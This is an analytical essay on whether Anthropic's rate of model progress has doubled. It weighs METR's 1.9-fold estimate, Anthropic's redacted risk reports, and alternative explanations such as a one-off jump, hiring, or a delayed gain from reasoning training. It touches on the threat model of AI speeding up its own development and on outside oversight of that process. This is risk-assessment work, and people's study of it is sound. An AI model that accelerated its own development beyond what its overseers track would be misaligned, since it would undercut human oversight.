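Extending the series from six months to a year reduces the margin by three-quarters. A second year reduces it by only another 2 points, while models gain 15 points in that time, or more if progress has sped up. A 15-point gain is about three doublings of the time horizon by Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

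Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the rate. Let p be the probability that a suspected acceleration is real, W the cost of waiting if it is real, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting now is better when

p · W > (1 − p) · F

In simulations by Ho and colleagues where one trend in ten accelerated, 23% of alarms were correct. Acting on such an alarm makes sense only if waiting during a real acceleration would do more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true if the response is to run more tests or collect more scores. It is much less obvious if the response is to halt a large training run, or if repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore the next one.

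Uncertainty about the rate also makes forecasts uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon in 2026, made when it was unclear whether the faster doubling time had replaced the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The paper doesn't take that figure literally, but still concludes that the forecast was too low. Waiting for a precise rate would have meant making no forecast, while a range covering both doubling times would have shown how much the forecast depended on which one held.

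The same standard should apply to claims that nothing has changed. With four models in six months and a scatter of 1 point, a true rate of 25 points a year could easily produce an estimate whose interval includes 15. A report of "no acceleration" based on such data is as weakly supported as a report of a sudden doubling. With so few models, it is better to publish the scores and the interval without a single headline rate.

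## A disputed case: whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled

Anthropic has a practical reason to settle on a rate, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the policy's wording as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". According to METR, the concern behind such a threshold is that extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up the research that produces better AI.

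A doubled rate of progress can mean twice Anthropic's own past rate or twice the rate it would have today without AI. Suppose progress has risen from 10 units a year to 19, a ratio of 1.9. If hiring alone would have raised the rate to 12, AI has multiplied it by only about 1.6. If the rate would instead have fallen to 9 because research had become harder, AI has multiplied it by about 2.1. Capability scores can be used only for the comparison with the past rate.

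### Estimates from August to November 2026

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) presents this as a comparison with the same research done without AI.

A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because nobody can measure an acceleration ratio precisely enough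 to tell 1.97 from 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also says, in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

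METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February report. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. It also criticised the survey of Anthropic staff that the argument relied on, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic published further estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR added newer unreleased models and raised the second figure to 1.9 in an assessment published on the same day as its review.

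Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so these results don't appear to simply reflect METR's expectations. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people, and they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

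The estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI also covers models that outsiders can't test, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists four of them. One is from 2022. Anthropic finished training the other three, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October 2026.

METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum user dprkay, who redrew METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

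METR also expresses the result without a fitted line. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This gives a ratio of 2, but the baseline starts five months earlier than the one METR uses for its overall judgement (March 2024 to October 2025).

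Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view but disagreed about parts of the evidence. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval because it also covers doubts about whether the AECI measures the right thing.

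According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference from 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.4 is probably the better guide to Anthropic's acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case competitors' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is more informative.

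The statistical interval alone doesn't settle whether the rate has doubled. Treating it as a rough probability distribution for the true ratio gives about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. To exclude 2 with an estimate of 1.9, the upper margin would have to shrink from 0.9 to less than 0.1, which would take about 80 times as many independent scores over the same period. The interval may also be too narrow if METR or Anthropic chose October 2025 as the breakpoint after seeing the scores.

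### Doubts about the baseline and the tasks

METR's ratio is sensitive to the slower, earlier rate. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth was unusually low between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured earlier rate, the same recent progress would be a 1.5-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one.

METR's other main worry is that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. The acceleration may not extend to tasks that METR, according to Chan and Huamani, calls "messy". If progress on messy tasks had continued at its old rate, an index that gave them half the weight would show a ratio of about 1.45.

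The index may also miss some progress. METR says AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and it saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. Model 2 illustrates the understatement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a discussion of the Risk Report, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, but improved much more on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it was intended only for internal use.

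Mowshowitz describes the 1.5 points as about a month of progress, but that conversion depends on the disputed rate. At 15 points a year, 1.5 points is five weeks of progress, while at 29 it is less than three weeks.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

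METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The public version therefore includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also removed the detailed description of METR's data access and the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. In a few cases, Anthropic had considered information too sensitive to give METR.

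Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

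McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress and its position relative to the policy's threshold. The report would be most useful if it included the AECI scores with their uncertainties, the date assigned to each model, and the fits that METR tried. Those details would let outsiders check the ratio without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

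For now, readers can check the plotted scores more easily than the causes of the acceleration. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case. That may be so, but other analysts could find such ambiguous evidence weaker.

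### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Causes other than AI, such as new staff or better training methods, can also raise the rate of progress, so an acceleration of 1.9 doesn't mean that AI has made research 1.9 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this substantially uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which rules out one major alternative to AI as the explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than contributing autonomously. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

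The surveys are the weakest part of this evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company.

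A 12-fold gain in individual productivity is compatible with a doubling of the company's rate of progress. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of its original time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast. Further increases in self-reported productivity could therefore have little effect on the company's rate of progress.

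There is also evidence for other causes. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation was a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic redacted.

The share attributed to AI matters for the policy because the threshold excludes acceleration from other causes. If AI accounts for a share s of the increase in the rate, and the measured ratio is A, AI's contribution alone gives a ratio of

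1 + s · (A − 1)

With A at 1.9 and s at 0.8, this is 1.72, which is below the threshold. But the policy compares progress with the rate before AI assistance, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. If AI made research faster by a fraction g in that baseline period, the result has to be multiplied by 1 + g.

| Measured acceleration | AI's contribution, no AI help in the baseline | AI's contribution, baseline already 20% faster |
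|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

With METR's central figures, AI's contribution reaches a factor of 2 if AI had already sped up research by about 16% in the baseline period. Anthropic could therefore be below or above its threshold with the same benchmark scores. This makes it reasonable for Ajeya Cotra to think Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold, but the 1.9 figure alone doesn't establish that it has.

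### Whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. Anthropic's scores may therefore have jumped once and then continued to rise at the old rate. Mowshowitz considers this interpretation valid if one looks only at public models, though he was always sceptical of it.

The announcement came about halfway through METR's year of faster progress, where a jump has the largest effect on a fitted slope. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Suppose the four extra months were a single jump, with no change in the underlying rate. A separate line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would then be 1.5 times as steep as the earlier line, or about 1.4 times as steep if the two lines had to meet in October 2025. To produce the whole ratio of 1.9, the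 jump would have to equal seven months of progress with separate lines, or almost ten if the lines had to meet. A jump of the size Todd described could therefore explain about half of the measured acceleration.

Scores from later models are a better test. In the six months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best score should have risen by about 8 AECI points at the old rate and by 14 or 15 at the new one. Mowshowitz argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule out a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate. dprkay agrees that METR's assessment rebuts that explanation.

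This evidence is persuasive but depends on few models. The two predictions differ by about 6 or 7 points, roughly the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, and AECI scores may be similarly uncertain. Several later models would normally reduce this uncertainty, but two of the unreleased ones add little independent information if dprkay is right that they are checkpoints of models already on the graph. Each scores only 1.6 or 1.7 points away from its public counterpart.

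The estimated rate also depends on the dates assigned to unreleased models. Suppose an unreleased model finishes training in October 2026, scores 29 points above the October 2025 level, and would not be released for another two months. Dating it by the end of training gives a rate of 29 points a year, while dating it by release gives about 25. Either rule is legitimate if it applies to every model, but using release dates for public models and training dates for unreleased ones would make the recent trend too steep.

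dprkay proposes a combination of a jump and a faster trend. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before. If the faster trend begins ten weeks later, the ratio is 1.69. A delay is plausible because researchers need time to learn to use a much better model, and training the next model also takes time. These refits use an existing graph, which dprkay had an AI system modify, and come without uncertainty intervals. Both ratios lie within METR's interval, so they don't contradict its estimate.

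The refits may give a lower ratio than METR's estimate mainly because the period before Mythos Preview already includes some faster progress from late 2025, so the lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that recent progress was slower. dprkay puts the slope of the Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year, about the same as METR's recent trend. Dividing that slope by 1.63 gives an earlier slope of 17 to 18 points, compared with about 15 before METR's breakpoint.

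Restricting the series to one family of models also changes the estimated slope. Without the Mythos models, dprkay finds a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, which is steeper than the slope for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the weaker family would soon overtake the stronger one. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos models to train smaller ones, which would let the smaller models catch up temporarily. However, two of the newest models are already close to the Mythos trend, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

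METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully settle the cause of the jump. A developer can train one unusually large model without its compute growing faster in the long run. dprkay wonders whether METR ruled out compute only as the cause of the steeper slope. If so, a large training run could still have caused the jump, while something else sped up progress afterwards.

dprkay's current hypothesis is that Anthropic's rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. Eight months at 1.5 and four at 2 would average 1.67, so this account still needs a jump to reach METR's 1.9. It also matters for the policy, because a recent doubling has not yet shown that it will be sustained.

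### Whether the 2024 speed-up reached Anthropic later

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's trend changed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so METR may have measured the same speed-up from reasoning models that OpenAI had seen earlier. This explanation doesn't require AI to be speeding up research.

The size of METR's estimate fits this argument. If the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in the ECI frontier in April 2024 had reached Anthropic 18 months later, it would have produced a ratio of 1.9, which matches METR's figure. The match may well be a coincidence, because both estimates have wide intervals, but it shows that progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing much of the research.

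The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's breakpoint. If Anthropic's rate had risen 1.9-fold in February, the line fitted from March 2024 to October 2025 would have included 38% of the increase, and the rate after October would have been only 1.4 times the slope of that line. nostalgebraist's explanation can produce the full 1.9 only if most of the benefit from reasoning training arrived well after the first such model. This could have happened if Anthropic expanded that training later than OpenAI did.

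Other developers also use AI in their research, so if AI assistance were the main cause, their progress should have sped up again after 2025, though perhaps less than Anthropic's. Under nostalgebraist's explanation, developers that sped up in 2024 would not necessarily have sped up again.

The public ECI frontier shows little sign of a second acceleration. It rose from 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The ratio of this rate to the slope of Epoch AI's bent line after April 2024, 15.5 points a year, is about 1.1. The comparison is rough because it uses only two endpoints, which come from different editions of the index. Varying Gemini 3 Pro's score across its interval gives ratios between 0.7 and 1.3. Public scores also omit the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

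METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers lies between this result and the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Part of the gap could come from Anthropic catching up with the frontier. If Anthropic was five months behind in October 2025 and level a year later, it made 17 months of frontier progress in 12 months. Its rate of progress would then be 1.4 times the frontier's, even if the frontier moved at a constant speed.

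The absolute rates favour METR's interpretation if an AECI point is about as large as an ECI point. Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points a year would then already match the public frontier's rate since 2024, and its recent rate of 29 would be almost twice as high. If Anthropic had undergone the same speed-up later, its rate should have risen from a lower value to about 15. But Anthropic calculates its own index, so the two units may differ.

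In its published conclusions, METR agrees with nostalgebraist that the early baseline may have been unusually low and that non-AI causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. They disagree mainly about what has kept the rate high since then. METR's argument that AI has done so depends on staff interviews, internal measurements and ruling out faster compute growth. Ruling out faster compute growth does not rule out a delayed benefit from reasoning training, because a better training method can raise scores without faster growth in total compute.

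Data on how Anthropic's reinforcement learning changed during 2025 and 2026 would help distinguish between the explanations. METR had access to such data, but it isn't public. Later scores will also help, because a one-time benefit from a new training method should eventually fade, while a speed-up from AI assistance should continue or grow as the assistants improve.

### How each choice changes the ratio

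The table combines the published estimates with the calculations above. The rows for a higher baseline, AI's share and the public frontier are illustrative calculations, not estimates by METR or Anthropic.

| Choice | Alternative | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | Anthropic's models, public and unreleased, with a breakpoint in October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Analysis choices | Lowest and highest results among METR's alternatives | 1.1 and 2.9 |
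| Unreleased models | Leave out the newest ones, as in the Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| Developers | Include models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Public frontier | ECI endpoints, November 2025 to September 2026, against the slope since April 2024 | About 1.1 |
| Shape of the trend | Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| Timing of the new slope | The same jump, with the faster trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
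| Jump only | Scores jump at Mythos Preview, then rise at the old rate | 1.0 by definition |
| Baseline | Normal earlier rate 25% higher than measured | 1.5 |
| Cause | Count only the 80% of the increase attributed to AI | 1.7 |
| Cause and baseline | The same 80%, with AI already speeding up research by 20% in the baseline period | 2.1 |
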